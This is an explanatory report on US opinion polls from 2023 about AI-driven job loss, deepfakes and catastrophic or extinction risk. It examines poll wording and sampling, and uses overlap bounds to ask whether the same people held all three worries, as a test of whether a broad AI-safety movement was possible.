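# Did the same people fear AI job loss, deepfakes and catastrophe in 2023? What the polls show

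## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of American opinion polls in 2023. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, lists about 28 high-quality surveys from that year. The polls repeatedly found people worried that AI would take jobs, that fake video and audio would deceive the public, and that AI might slip out of human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. For each of these worries, at least one pollster found a majority who shared it. Some campaigners and journalists have concluded that a broad movement was possible, uniting screenwriters, office workers and researchers who fear extinction. Others think the majorities would have split as soon as anyone tried to organise them. Published totals alone cannot settle this, because they don't show whether the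 same people held all three worries.

Job worry is concern that AI will remove jobs, and pollsters get very different figures when they ask about the respondent's own job than when they ask about jobs across the country. Deepfake worry is concern about deceptive AI-made video, images or audio. Catastrophic-risk concern covers loss of control over AI, a large disaster, and human extinction, which are separate fears with separate survey questions. The dispute is over whether a latent constituency exists, meaning people who share a concern and would back common demands but whom nobody has yet organised.

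### What happened in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On 28 March, according to TRT World, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training large language models. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed it. The laboratories did not pause, but Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and noted that voters "began to repeatedly express concern to pollsters". In May the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence CAIS statement, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Hollywood's writers were on strike from 2 May to 27 September,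 and the actors joined them partway through. AI became central to both guilds' demands, according to Disconnect's *The act of writing is not typing* (2023).

### The case that a movement was there

The idea took shape in stages, beginning before the famous letters. In a Monmouth University poll published in February 2023, 55% of Americans thought AI could eventually threaten human existence, and 55% wanted a federal agency to regulate it much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Stein-Perlman (2023) drew the conclusion in his title, *The public supports regulating AI for safety*. A month later, twelve days before the pause letter, Deogin (2023) published *We are fighting a shared battle*. Two camps of AI critics were then quarrelling in public. "AI safety" people worried mostly about extinction, while "AI ethics" people worried about bias, exploitation and other harms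 already under way. Deogin argued that both camps opposed the same handful of companies, whose power nobody checked. Both would therefore gain from slower research, less hype and closer government scrutiny, whichever camp was right about how capable AI would become. In Deogin's view, a broad coalition could mobilise the worry the public already felt.

After the letter, people began using the polls as an argument. Holly Elmore, who started campaigning for a pause in April 2023, recalled in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that the polls had shown "wild support". On the labour side, the Los Angeles Times column *The writers' strike is only the beginning* (2023) presented the strike as the start of a wider rebellion against AI, and The Markup's *The Writers Strike Over AI Is Bigger Than Hollywood* (2023) raised the hope that it would galvanise other industries. A writer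 interviewed for Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* called the strikers a "canary in the coal mine", warning every other worker in the country.

The idea that 2023 was a missed chance came later. Waging Nonviolence (2025) found no mass mobilisation over AI anywhere and counted the 2023 strikes among a few "sparks of visible resistance". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an opinion piece of April 2026, blamed the safety field for sounding the alarm before it had built a coalition that could turn people's anxiety into politics, which left a vacuum for lobbyists and populists to fill. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, saw "the seeds of a grassroots AI governance movement" in polls from 2023 and 2024, and complained that almost no major safety organisation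 had tried to build a coalition. Together, these pieces make a claim that deserves a fair hearing: by the summer of 2023 most Americans were uneasy about AI for several reasons at once, those reasons led back to the same few companies, one demand (slow down, under public control) would have answered most of them, and a union was already on strike, so only the organising was missing.

That claim sounds more certain than the polling justifies. The 2026 post relies on the finding that 77% of Americans had little or no trust in business and government to use AI responsibly. People could feel that distrust and have any of the three worries, or none.

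### The case against

The fullest argument on the other side comes from the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). Leicht accepts that the public favours regulation, but denies that much of this support comes from fear of losing control of AI or of its misuse. Anyone building a movement would therefore have to draw on job fears, environmental worries, dislike of big technology firms and fear of inequality. Organisers would then present this support to politicians as what he calls a "latent constituency". He expects such a movement to go wrong because movements hold together around a few fixed demands, while useful safety demands keep changing with the technology. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for rules triggered by a set amount of training computation, would have been nearly useless by the time he wrote. Supporters also cannot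 see the risk of extinction fall, whereas road-safety campaigners can watch deaths fall and move on from seat belts to speed limits. He therefore expects that the movement would drift or be taken over by louder causes, and that politicians would start to discount honest public worry as something funders had manufactured. He would rather see narrow groups organise around their own issues, such as artists around copyright.

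Others have reached parts of this position earlier or by different arguments. In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (December 2022), Matthew Barnett warned safety advocates not to ally with the digital artists who were then protesting against AI images. He argued that the artists did not share the fear of extinction, so the rules they wanted would reduce that risk only by coincidence, and that tight copyright limits on training data might even deprive researchers of material they needed to make AI safe. In 2023, AI Impacts raised a different doubt, noting that concern was broad but hardly anyone named AI as the country's most important problem. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (April 2026), Shakeel Hashim called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition then forming against AI.

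Leicht's premise about motives matters most here. He offers no survey to support it, but argues from the movement's record that years of magazine covers never turned extinction risk into a political platform. Survey data can, at least in principle, help show whether the people who wanted AI regulated in 2023 were thinking of their jobs, fake videos, catastrophe or all three.

### How to read a poll

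A poll uses answers from a small sample, usually between 1,000 and about 11,000 people in the surveys discussed here, to describe some 260 million American adults. Its accuracy depends heavily on how those people were chosen. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports a survey of 11,201 adults conducted between 31 July and 6 August. All of them belong to a probability panel, a standing group that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random, so that nearly every adult has some chance of selection. YouGov, which ran many of the year's AI polls, uses an opt-in panel. People sign up online, usually for small rewards, and the firm picks a sample of these volunteers that resembles the country. Opt-in polls are fast and cheap, and good ones are often close to the truth, but nobody can work out what chance a given American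 had of being asked.

Both kinds of pollster then weight the answers. Suppose graduates are 40% of adults but 50% of those who replied. Each graduate's answer then counts as 0.8 of a person and everyone else's as 1.2, so graduates make up 40% of the weighted sample. Pollsters do the same for age, sex, race, party and so on. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) describes its sample of 2,444 adults as "post-stratified", the technical term for this weighting. Weighting can only correct for traits that the pollster has measured. If people who join online panels know more about AI than others of the same age and education, or fear it less, the weights will not remove the difference.

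The margin of error covers the luck of the draw and nothing else. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With an even split, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for a poll of 1,000 people and just under 1 for Pew's 11,201, though weighting widens it somewhat. A subgroup of 150 people within a larger poll has a margin of about 8 points, which is why results for small groups vary so much from one poll to the next. Opt-in pollsters often publish a margin too, but theirs rests on the assumption that the weighting has worked.

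Question wording can change a poll result much more than sampling error does. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the wording and order of questions, biased answering and unrepresentative samples among the main hazards in reading AI surveys. In an example from AI Impacts, the median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 1% in one survey and 15% in another. Who wrote the questions also matters. The AI Policy Institute, which AI Impacts describes as an advocacy organisation that favours caution, commissioned its first poll from YouGov in August 2023. Its press release, carried in the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023), reported concern among "voters of all political affiliations" alongside a call for legislation. The institute's advocacy is a reason to check the questions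 behind its headlines, but not to discard its results.

How much a reader can learn about overlap depends on whether the pollster releases toplines, crosstabs or microdata. The topline is the percentage of the whole sample giving each answer. A crosstab splits the answers to one question by group, or by the answers to another question. Microdata are the file of every respondent's answers, from which anyone can compute any combination. Monmouth found that 55% see a threat to human existence and 55% want a federal regulator. These may be the same people, but the toplines would be identical if many in the first group opposed the regulator and people with other worries supported it. A crosstab of the two questions would show how much the groups overlap. If two firms ask the questions of different samples, no such crosstab is possible.

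### Five conditions

The claim that a joint movement had a latent constituency in 2023 consists of five claims that need different kinds of evidence.

1. **Many people held each worry.** Toplines can establish this, as long as the reader keeps track of what each pollster asked: "could AI end humanity one day?" and "are you worried that it will?" are different questions.
2. **The same people held them.** This takes crosstabs of one worry by another, or microdata. Toplines from one sample can at best set limits to the overlap.
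3. **They wanted compatible remedies.** A striking screenwriter may want consent and pay for the use of a script, while a pause campaigner wants nobody to train a larger model. Both will tell a pollster that they favour "regulation", so that answer settles little.
4. **A shared message could reach them.** Talk of extinction might make people more worried about jobs, or might crowd the subject out. The way to find out is an experiment in which researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers.
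5. **They cared enough to act.** Worry that people voice only when a pollster raises the subject wins no votes and fills no streets.

Of the five, overlap is the one organisers could most easily do without. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (November 2025) that the climate movement can handle much internal disagreement because all its parts want to slow the heating of the planet. A 2024 case suggests the same can happen with AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits from developers of the largest models, before the governor vetoed it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* presents the union's letter as a protest against copied voices and lost jobs from people ready to back almost any law against AI, though a later open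 letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk. On that reading, safety campaigners and actors backed the bill for different reasons. If the worries of 2023 belonged to different people, those groups could still form an alliance, but it would depend almost entirely on whether their remedies were compatible.

The date of the evidence also matters, because opinion was changing quickly even within the period in question. The share of Americans whom Pew counted as more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. A 2025 study that measures several worries in the same people can show that they tend to go together, which is a fair clue to 2023, but it cannot show how many people held all of them in the summer of 2023, when nearly half of the public was still undecided about many of AI's effects.

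## How many people held each fear in 2023?

About a dozen pollsters produced most of the American figures for 2023, and few asked about all three worries. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue updated until January 2024, gives the date, sample size and main results of each poll. Its compiler, Zach Stein-Perlman, had argued in February 2023 that the public supported regulating AI, but he included results that didn't fit his argument and flagged sponsors he thought might have a stake in the answers.

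Most sponsors had no obvious stake beyond publicity. Monmouth and Quinnipiac are universities with polling institutes. Reuters and Axios are news organisations that hired the polling firms Ipsos and Morning Consult. The Harris Poll worked with Harvard's Center for American Political Studies (CAPS) and with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Pew takes no positions on policy, but the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) does. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the press release for AIPI's first poll, said that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that AIPI would fill that role. It added that public discussion had focused on jobs, whereas AIPI would concentrate on catastrophe and extinction. AI Impacts also warns that Public First, a British research firm, and Rethink Priorities, the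 research group behind Rethink Priorities (2023), may have an agenda. It says Rethink Priorities might choose which surveys to release based on their results.

YouGov asked the most questions, mostly on its own initiative. On 3 April it asked 20,810 adults three of them, and published the one on extinction as *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). It changed that question a week later and returned to the original on 20 November. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) covered jobs, realistic images and extinction in one June questionnaire. Its *AI and Jobs* (2023) followed in late July, and in late August it asked about 15 possible consequences of AI. Pew Research Center had the largest random sample, and its *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) gives the exact questions. The remaining rows in the table come from AI Impacts.

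| Date (2023 unless stated) | Pollster | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, published 2023 | MITRE/Harris | 2,050, online | Concern about malicious uses of AI | 78% concerned |
| January | YouGov | 1,000, online | More or fewer jobs because of AI | 46% fewer, 14% more |
| January | Monmouth | 805, phone | AI's effect on jobs and the economy | 73% hurt, 19% help |
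| January | Monmouth | same | Worry about a threat to human existence | 55% worried, 44% not |
| March | Public First | 2,052 adults, online | AI's effect on unemployment | 52% increase, 11% decrease |
| March | Public First | same | Chance that AI causes extinction within 100 years | Median 1% |
| 3 April | YouGov | 20,810 adults, online | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% concerned, 40% not |
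| 7–11 April | YouGov | 1,000 citizens, online | Same, with a rebuilt lead-in | 46% concerned |
| April | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults, online | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely | 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 |
| May | Reuters/Ipsos | 4,415, online | AI's uncontrollable effects could put humankind's future at risk | 61% agree |
| May | Quinnipiac | 1,819, phone | AI as a danger or a benefit to humanity | 54% danger, 31% benefit |
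| 1–5 June | YouGov | 2,000 citizens, online | Number of jobs in the US | 54% decrease, 12% increase |
| 1–5 June | YouGov | Workers in that sample | Number of jobs in own industry | 33% decrease, 16% increase |
| 1–5 June | YouGov | 2,000 citizens | Hyper-realistic AI images, good or bad for society | 39% bad, 25% good |
| June | Rethink Priorities | 2,407, online | Probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 15% |
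| July | Harvard CAPS/Harris | 2,068 registered voters, online | Misinformation as a real risk of AI | 79% |
| 18–21 July | AIPI/YouGov | 1,001 voters, online | Likelihood that AI accidentally causes a catastrophic event | 86% at least somewhat likely |
| 18–21 July | AIPI/YouGov | same | Concern about a threat to the human race | 76% at least somewhat concerned |
| 20–28 July | YouGov | 1,045 workers, online | Concern about losing own job, hours or pay to AI | 35% concerned, 60% not |
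| 31 July–6 August | Pew Research Center | 11,201 adults, random panel | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% concerned, 10% excited |
| August | Axios/Morning Consult | 2,203, online | A point after which humans cannot regain control of AI | 65% definitely or probably |
| 21–27 August | YouGov | 1,000 citizens, online | Concern about misleading deepfakes | 60% very concerned |
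| 21–27 August | YouGov | same | Concern about the replacement of human jobs | 50% very concerned |
| 20 November | YouGov | 1,989 adults, online | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% concerned, 47% not |

### Jobs: the country's and one's own

In late January 2023, two pollsters asked Americans how AI would affect jobs. Monmouth found that 73% thought AI would hurt jobs and the economy, while YouGov found that 46% expected fewer jobs. The polls were less than a week apart, so most of the 27-point gap must come from the questions. Monmouth's interviewers asked people by telephone whether AI would help or hurt, and only 8% chose neither. In YouGov's online poll, 40% chose neither more jobs nor fewer. Monmouth's question was also broader, since someone who expected lower wages but the same number of jobs could reasonably answer that AI would hurt jobs and the economy.

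Several other polls also found fewer pessimists when more people stayed uncommitted. In Public First's March poll, 37% did not commit themselves and 52% expected higher unemployment. The figures were 34% and 54% in YouGov's June poll, and 28% and 60% in a September poll of likely voters by the progressive group Data for Progress. Because pessimism rose with each successive poll, part of the increase may be a real change of mind over the year, and these figures alone are not enough to separate the two causes. The Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in July allowed no third answer, and 63% chose "destroy jobs" over "add jobs". Together, the polls suggest that about half of Americans expected AI to shrink employment in 2023, and that another tenth to a quarter leaned that way when pressed.

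Context may have affected Public First's figure too. Its list of questions, *Poll on Artificial Intelligence (USA)*, has the unemployment item after more than 80 others, on subjects from the respondent's own personality to homework. By that point people had probably thought about AI for longer than they ever had before.

Expecting fewer jobs is also different from worrying about job loss. In April, Ipsos found the country split 43% to 42% on whether AI's benefits to efficiency and productivity outweighed the potential job loss, and 39% to 39% on whether new jobs would make up for the lost ones. YouGov's August question came closest to measuring job worry. Half of respondents were very concerned about "the replacement of human jobs", and at least two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned. Public First's respondents treated rising unemployment as the most important of seven possible risks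 from advanced AI.

Most Americans believed AI would hurt jobs years before ChatGPT was released, though they had not done much about it. When Monmouth asked its help-or-hurt question in 2015, 72% answered that AI would hurt jobs and the economy, compared with 73% in 2023. In 2017 Northeastern University and Gallup found that 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created.

People were much less worried about their own work. In a June YouGov survey, 54% of all respondents expected AI to reduce jobs in the country, while 33% of workers expected it to reduce jobs in their own industry and 34% expected no effect there. When YouGov repeated the industry question seven weeks later, 41% expected a reduction, a larger rise than sampling error would normally produce. News may explain the rise, since Hollywood's actors had joined the writers on strike in between. The other survey questions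 may also explain it, because the published July questions were all about work and began with the state of the job market.

The July survey also contains the year's clearest question on personal job worry. YouGov asked workers how concerned they were that they would lose their job, or some of their hours or pay, because of AI. 12% were very concerned, 23% were somewhat concerned, and 33% were not concerned at all. Workers made up about half the sample, so the 35% who were very or somewhat concerned were roughly 18% of adult citizens. In the full sample, 2% said they had already lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 74% knew nobody who had. A majority of adults therefore worried about employment in general, but slightly under a fifth worried about their own job, hours or pay.

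### Deepfakes

YouGov's August poll is the best evidence on deepfake worry, because the same 1,000 people rated deepfakes and jobs on the same scale. Statista's *Concerns among adults in the United States about spread of artificial intelligence* (2023), which reprints one of YouGov's charts, shows that the poll asked how concerned people were about the possibility of AI resulting in "the spread of misleading video and audio deep fakes". Deepfakes ranked highest of the 15 consequences, with about 60% of people very concerned and another 25% somewhat concerned. Political propaganda came next, with 55% very concerned, while 50% were very concerned about jobs.

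The word "misleading" accounts for much of the concern in that question, since few people will tell a pollster that they are relaxed about being misled. In June YouGov had asked about the same technology without naming a harm, describing it as advances that allow "the creation of hyper-realistic images". Only 39% called those advances a bad thing for society, while 25% called them a good thing and 36% weren't sure. The gap between 39% and 85% is the largest wording effect on any of the three worries within a single pollster's work, though the questions also differ in form, since one asks whether the technology is good or bad and the other asks how concerned people are.

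Most respondents also had moral objections to deepfakes. In mid-August, YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) asked whether various uses of AI were always, sometimes or never morally acceptable. For impersonating another person's voice or appearance, 59% said never and 22% said always or sometimes. For deepfakes in journalism, 63% said never.

Other pollsters also got high figures when they asked about related fears. In July, Harvard CAPS/Harris asked about five possible risks of AI. The spread of misinformation ranked highest, with 79% thinking the risk was real, followed by massive fraud at 75%. In the AIPI poll that month, the use of AI to hack personal data ranked highest of seven risks, at 81%. The figures were lower when Axios and Morning Consult asked about consequences. Half of Americans expected AI misinformation to affect who won the 2024 election, and a third said they would trust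 the result less because of AI (Axios, 2023).

In June, 42% told YouGov they had seen a realistic AI-generated image of a person and 21% weren't sure, so most of this worry did not come from anything people knew they had seen. The ranking was similar in 2020, when misinformation and automation topped the list of AI uses that concerned people in a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey.

### Loss of control, disaster and extinction

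YouGov's August ranking, which deepfakes topped, almost certainly did not include extinction. YouGov's article gave figures for only eight of the 15 items, but the pollster asked the same question again in March 2025, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full list. That list also has 15 items, including the eight known from 2023, so the 2023 list was very probably the same. It includes harmful weapons but not human extinction, which YouGov asked about separately. The item closest to loss of control is "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", which many people would take to mean something like a bank letting software refuse loans. The ranking is therefore not evidence that people chose deepfakes over extinction when offered both, though the separate questions suggest they would have. On extinction, 18% or 19% were very concerned in each of YouGov's three 2023 polls, compared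 with 60% on deepfakes.

Majorities in two 2023 polls thought humans could lose control of AI. In May, 67% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI would have unpredictable consequences which "we ultimately won't be able to control". In August, 65% told Axios and Morning Consult that there was a threshold after which humans could not take back control of the AI they had created, though only 21% said "definitely". Those who believed in the threshold typically guessed that it would arrive within five years. Both questions were about what people expected, so they don't show how many were afraid. In a 2021 survey by the Stevens Institute of Technology and Morning Consult, 67% were concerned about AI "becoming uncontrollable", which suggests that this unease also predates ChatGPT.

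In 2023, competent pollsters put the share of Americans worried or pessimistic about human survival at 43%, 46%, 54%, 55%, 61% and 76%. The differences have identifiable causes.

YouGov ran the most careful test, asking about extinction twice with different questions beforehand. On 3 April, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". That question came third in the poll, after one on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another that quoted the pause letter on "profound risks to society and humanity". Following comments on social media and in the press, YouGov revised the sequence and polled 1,000 citizens between 7 and 11 April. It dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question later. It first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years from any cause. It also listed AI alongside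 eight other possible causes, and asked about concern only after letting people call extinction by AI impossible, as 10% did. The share concerned was again 46%.

Naming a cause probably raised the figure, though the lead-in did not produce it. Before showing the list, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Afterwards, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it, and 66% that a world war would. Fearing extinction by nuclear weapons more than extinction in general is incoherent, and YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general claim that contains it. On the same list, 25% were concerned about extinction by alien invasion. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) and just ahead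 of an act of God (42%).

In January, 55% of people told Monmouth they were worried that AI could threaten human existence. This was a milder question than YouGov's in April about the end of humanity, and Monmouth asked it by phone rather than online. All but 1% of Monmouth's respondents took a side, whereas 13% of YouGov's weren't sure. Monmouth's figure is most useful for showing a trend. Only 44% were worried in 2015, so this fear had grown by 11 points before GPT-4 or the pause letter appeared, while Monmouth's job figure had barely moved.

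The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 61% is a weaker measure of fear. It counts people who believed that AI's uncontrollable effects *could* be harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk. Someone who puts the chance at 2% and never thinks about it could agree with that. Quinnipiac asked whether AI was a danger or a benefit to humanity, and the 54% who chose danger may have had mass unemployment or propaganda in mind rather than extinction.

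The highest figure, AIPI's 76%, is high mostly because of its answer scale. YouGov's April poll let people say they were very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned. AIPI's July poll, which YouGov carried out, offered extremely, very, somewhat and not at all concerned, and its published shares leave no room for a "not very concerned" group. The share who were not at all concerned was almost the same in both polls, 17% in April and 18% in July. People like the 23% who were "not very concerned" in April had no such answer in July, and "somewhat" was the natural alternative. Adding that 23% to the 46% who were very or somewhat concerned in April gives 69%, and a fall in the share who gave no opinion matches the remaining gap to 76%. The match could partly be luck, because AIPI polled voters and did so three months later. In AIPI's poll, 43% were extremely or very concerned. The press release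 also described the 76% as voters who *believe* AI could eventually threaten the human race, although the question was about concern.

The most dramatic number of the year came from the same kind of scale. AIPI's release first said that 83% of voters believed AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event", then gave 86% a few lines later. In the toplines, 28% called such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, which adds up to 86%, while 7% called it not at all likely. No combination of those answers makes 83%, and rounding cannot account for three points, so the 83% looks like a mistake. The release made a second mistake nearby when it compared 72% who wanted AI slowed with 8% who wanted it sped up. In the toplines, the 72% is paired with 12%, and the 8% belongs to another question.

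The 86% figure is correct, but more than a third of those people answered "somewhat likely". Only 53% thought a catastrophic accident very or extremely likely. The phrase "catastrophic accident" also doesn't specify a scale, so a long blackout would qualify. In March, Public First asked a more demanding question about seven dangers over the next 50 years, and 28% thought there was a real risk that AI could lead to a breakdown in human civilisation. AI ranked last of the seven, even though 56% of the same respondents were worried about it.

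Numerical estimates of the risk are the least reliable evidence, as the medians of 1% and 15% suggest. Public First, which got the 1%, asked for the chance that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct within a hundred years and offered six answers, of which 1% was the third lowest. Rethink Priorities, which got the 15%, asked in June about the slightly shorter period to 2100. The two medians would be close if people already had a number in mind, but most don't, so a short list of answers influences what they consider reasonable. AI Impacts concluded that true attitudes, "insofar as they exist", must be much lower than 15%, because people consistently rank several other risks above AI.

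Rethink Priorities' April poll supports that scepticism. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. When asked to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, 4% chose AI. But some low estimates are as unreliable as the high ones. Among Public First's respondents who put the risk below 1%, the most common reason, given by 53%, was that something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy civilisation. That explains why AI ranks below other threats, but gives no particular reason to think its risk is tiny.

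Three pollsters also tested the CAIS statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June, 55% agreed with it in YouGov's poll, where 27% weren't sure, and 59% agreed in Rethink Priorities' poll. In July, 70% agreed in AIPI's poll. People can agree with the statement without being afraid, so agreement is at best an upper estimate of concern about catastrophic risk. On the plainest question about fear of extinction, the share expressing fear was 46% twice in April and 43% in November. The claim that "most Americans feared extinction" in 2023 depends on questions about what AI "could" do or on generous response scales.

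### What Pew's 52% measured

The best-sampled poll of the year measured none of the three fears. Between 31 July and 6 August, Pew Research Center asked 11,201 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, and 52% said more concerned than excited, 36% equally concerned and excited, and 10% more excited than concerned. The phrase "daily life" points people towards phones, shops and workplaces, and the answers don't show what people were concerned about or how strongly. The 52% would include both people who find customer-service chatbots irritating and people who expect the end of the world.

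In the other questions it published from that survey, Pew asked whether AI was helping or hurting in eight areas, including health care, safe cars, policing and customer service, with each half of the sample asked about four. None concerned jobs, deepfakes or extinction. The worst result was for keeping personal information private, where 53% thought AI hurt more than it helped and 10% thought the reverse. The closest item to misinformation was finding accurate information online, where slightly more people saw help (33%) than harm (27%) and 40% were unsure. This result helps balance YouGov's deepfake figures, because Pew's question did not mention deception.

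Pew had asked the same question before. The share more concerned than excited had been 38% in December 2022 and 37% in November 2021, when the wording differed slightly. Concern grew by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 among those who had heard a little, so the growth did not come only from people hearing about AI for the first time. The shift in the first half of 2023 was general, but Pew's data don't show which fear drove it.

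### Britain

Since 2016 YouGov has asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Shortly after the CAIS statement, YouGov (2023) reported that 17% chose robots or AI, up from 7% in February 2022 and 5% in 2016. No other cause had gained since February 2022. Nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) were still chosen far more often, and Britons were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

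The figures of 17% for Britons and 46% for Americans are not directly comparable because the polls used different question formats. Americans rated each threat separately and could be concerned about all nine, as one in ten was. Britons had three choices. The American respondents to Rethink Priorities had one choice, and 4% chose AI. Polls that allow fewer choices leave out more of the people who worry about AI as one danger among many.

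Asked in a separate question what came to mind first about AI, 52% of Britons said everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society, and 17% said its apocalyptic potential. Yet 64% wanted the government to prepare realistic contingency plans against threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year. Many of the people who wanted plans evidently thought first of AI's more ordinary effects.

### Where the levels stood by 2025

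Later polls that repeated the 2023 questions show that worry about deepfakes and about jobs nationally held steady, while worry about extinction fell. In March 2025 YouGov found 58% very concerned about deepfakes and 48% about the replacement of jobs. Both figures were two points below August 2023, a change within the margin of error. Concern that AI would end the human race stood at 37%, nine points lower than in April 2023. A YouGov poll from the end of 2024 had found a similar 36%, according to the trade publisher MarketingProfs.

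Personal job worry stayed low as well. MarketingProfs reports that 72% were unconcerned about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 60% of workers in July 2023, though its figure may cover a different base. The summary of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an April 2025 poll, reports that Americans still expected AI to cause job losses but workers did not expect their own jobs to disappear. Workers had little reason to from experience, since most people knew nobody who had lost a job, hours or pay to AI: 74% in July 2023, 71% in August 2024 according to YouGov's *AI and Jobs*, and 76% in March 2025.

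General concern about AI had levelled off by 2025. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew's report on a June 2025 survey, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2023. The survey also asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. Their most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections, which is not one of the three fears. *What's scaring people about AI*, a 2025 study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, had participants rate 16 AI concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Only 2.4% of participants worried more about themselves than about society.

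The latest of these readings is from August 2025, and a flat trend is a poor predictor of later readings. Pew's measure was also flat from 2021 to 2022, then rose steeply within eight months.

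## How much overlap do the published totals prove?

If 55 of 100 people in a poll report one worry and 55 report another, at least 10 must have both, because two separate groups would require 110 people. But the published totals would not change if the same 55 people had both worries. Majorities worried about job loss and catastrophic risk in one sample therefore prove some overlap, though it may be small. If a majority also worries about deepfakes, there may be nobody who has all three worries.

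### Where the limits come from

Write *p* for the share of a sample holding one worry, *q* for the share holding another, and *n* for the share holding neither. Adding *p* and *q* counts the people with both worries twice, and the people with at least one worry make up 1 − *n* of the sample, so

overlap = *p* + *q* − (1 − *n*).

Toplines supply *p* and *q* but not *n*. The unknown *n* cannot fall below zero, and it cannot exceed the share of people who lack the more common worry. Those two extremes give the overlap bounds:

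max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(*p*, *q*).

Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935, though George Boole had worked with the same limits in 1854. Nobody can narrow them without more information, because either extreme is possible given the published totals.

If nobody holds all three worries, each person holds at most two, so the three shares add up to no more than 200%. Any excess over 200% must come from people who hold all three. If the shares are *p*, *q* and *r*, the overlap is therefore at least max(0, *p* + *q* + *r* − 2), and at most the smallest of the three shares. The shares must average more than two-thirds before anyone has to hold all three worries. If each worry is held by 60% of the sample, it is possible that nobody holds all three, but at least (*p* + *q* + *r* − 1)/2, or 40%, must hold two or more.

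### Why the questions must go to one sample

The bounds are valid only if *p* and *q* describe the same people. Two perfectly accurate polls of the same population in the same week would meet that condition, but the 2023 polls differed in date, wording, method and population.

Combining totals from different polls can produce very different minimum overlaps, even when all the pollsters are competent. Monmouth University (2023) found that 73% of adults expected AI to hurt jobs and the economy, and AIPI found that 76% of voters were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to the human race from AI. Together, these figures suggest that at least 49% of Americans held both views. In January, YouGov found that 46% expected fewer jobs, and in April it found that 46% were concerned about extinction, which suggests a minimum of zero.

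Even figures in the same article may come from different samples. In August, YouGov published an article with figures on job worry and on the morality of deepfakes, but the two sets of figures came from separate samples of 1,000.

### Pairs from the same sample

In 2023, several pollsters asked the same people about two of the fears, or something close to them. AI Impacts lists the July and March figures in this table.

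| Poll, 2023 | One view | Another view | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | AI will hurt jobs and the economy: 73% | Worried about a threat to human existence: 55% | 28% | 55% |
| Public First, March | AI will increase unemployment: 52% | Real risk that AI leads to a breakdown in civilisation: 28% | 0% | 28% |
| YouGov, June | Fewer US jobs: 54% | Agree with the CAIS statement: 55% | 9% | 54% |
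| Harvard CAPS/Harris, July | AI will destroy jobs: 63% | Misinformation is a real risk of AI: 79% | 42% | 63% |
| YouGov, August | Very concerned about deepfakes: 60% | Very concerned about replacement of jobs: 50% | 10% | 50% |

The January poll is the best evidence in the table for a joint movement. If at least 28% held both views, then at least half of the 55% who worried about human existence also expected AI to damage employment. That result depends on also counting the "somewhat worried". Only 25% of the sample were very worried, and all of them could in theory have been among the 27% who did not say that AI would hurt jobs. That is very unlikely, but the published totals don't rule it out.

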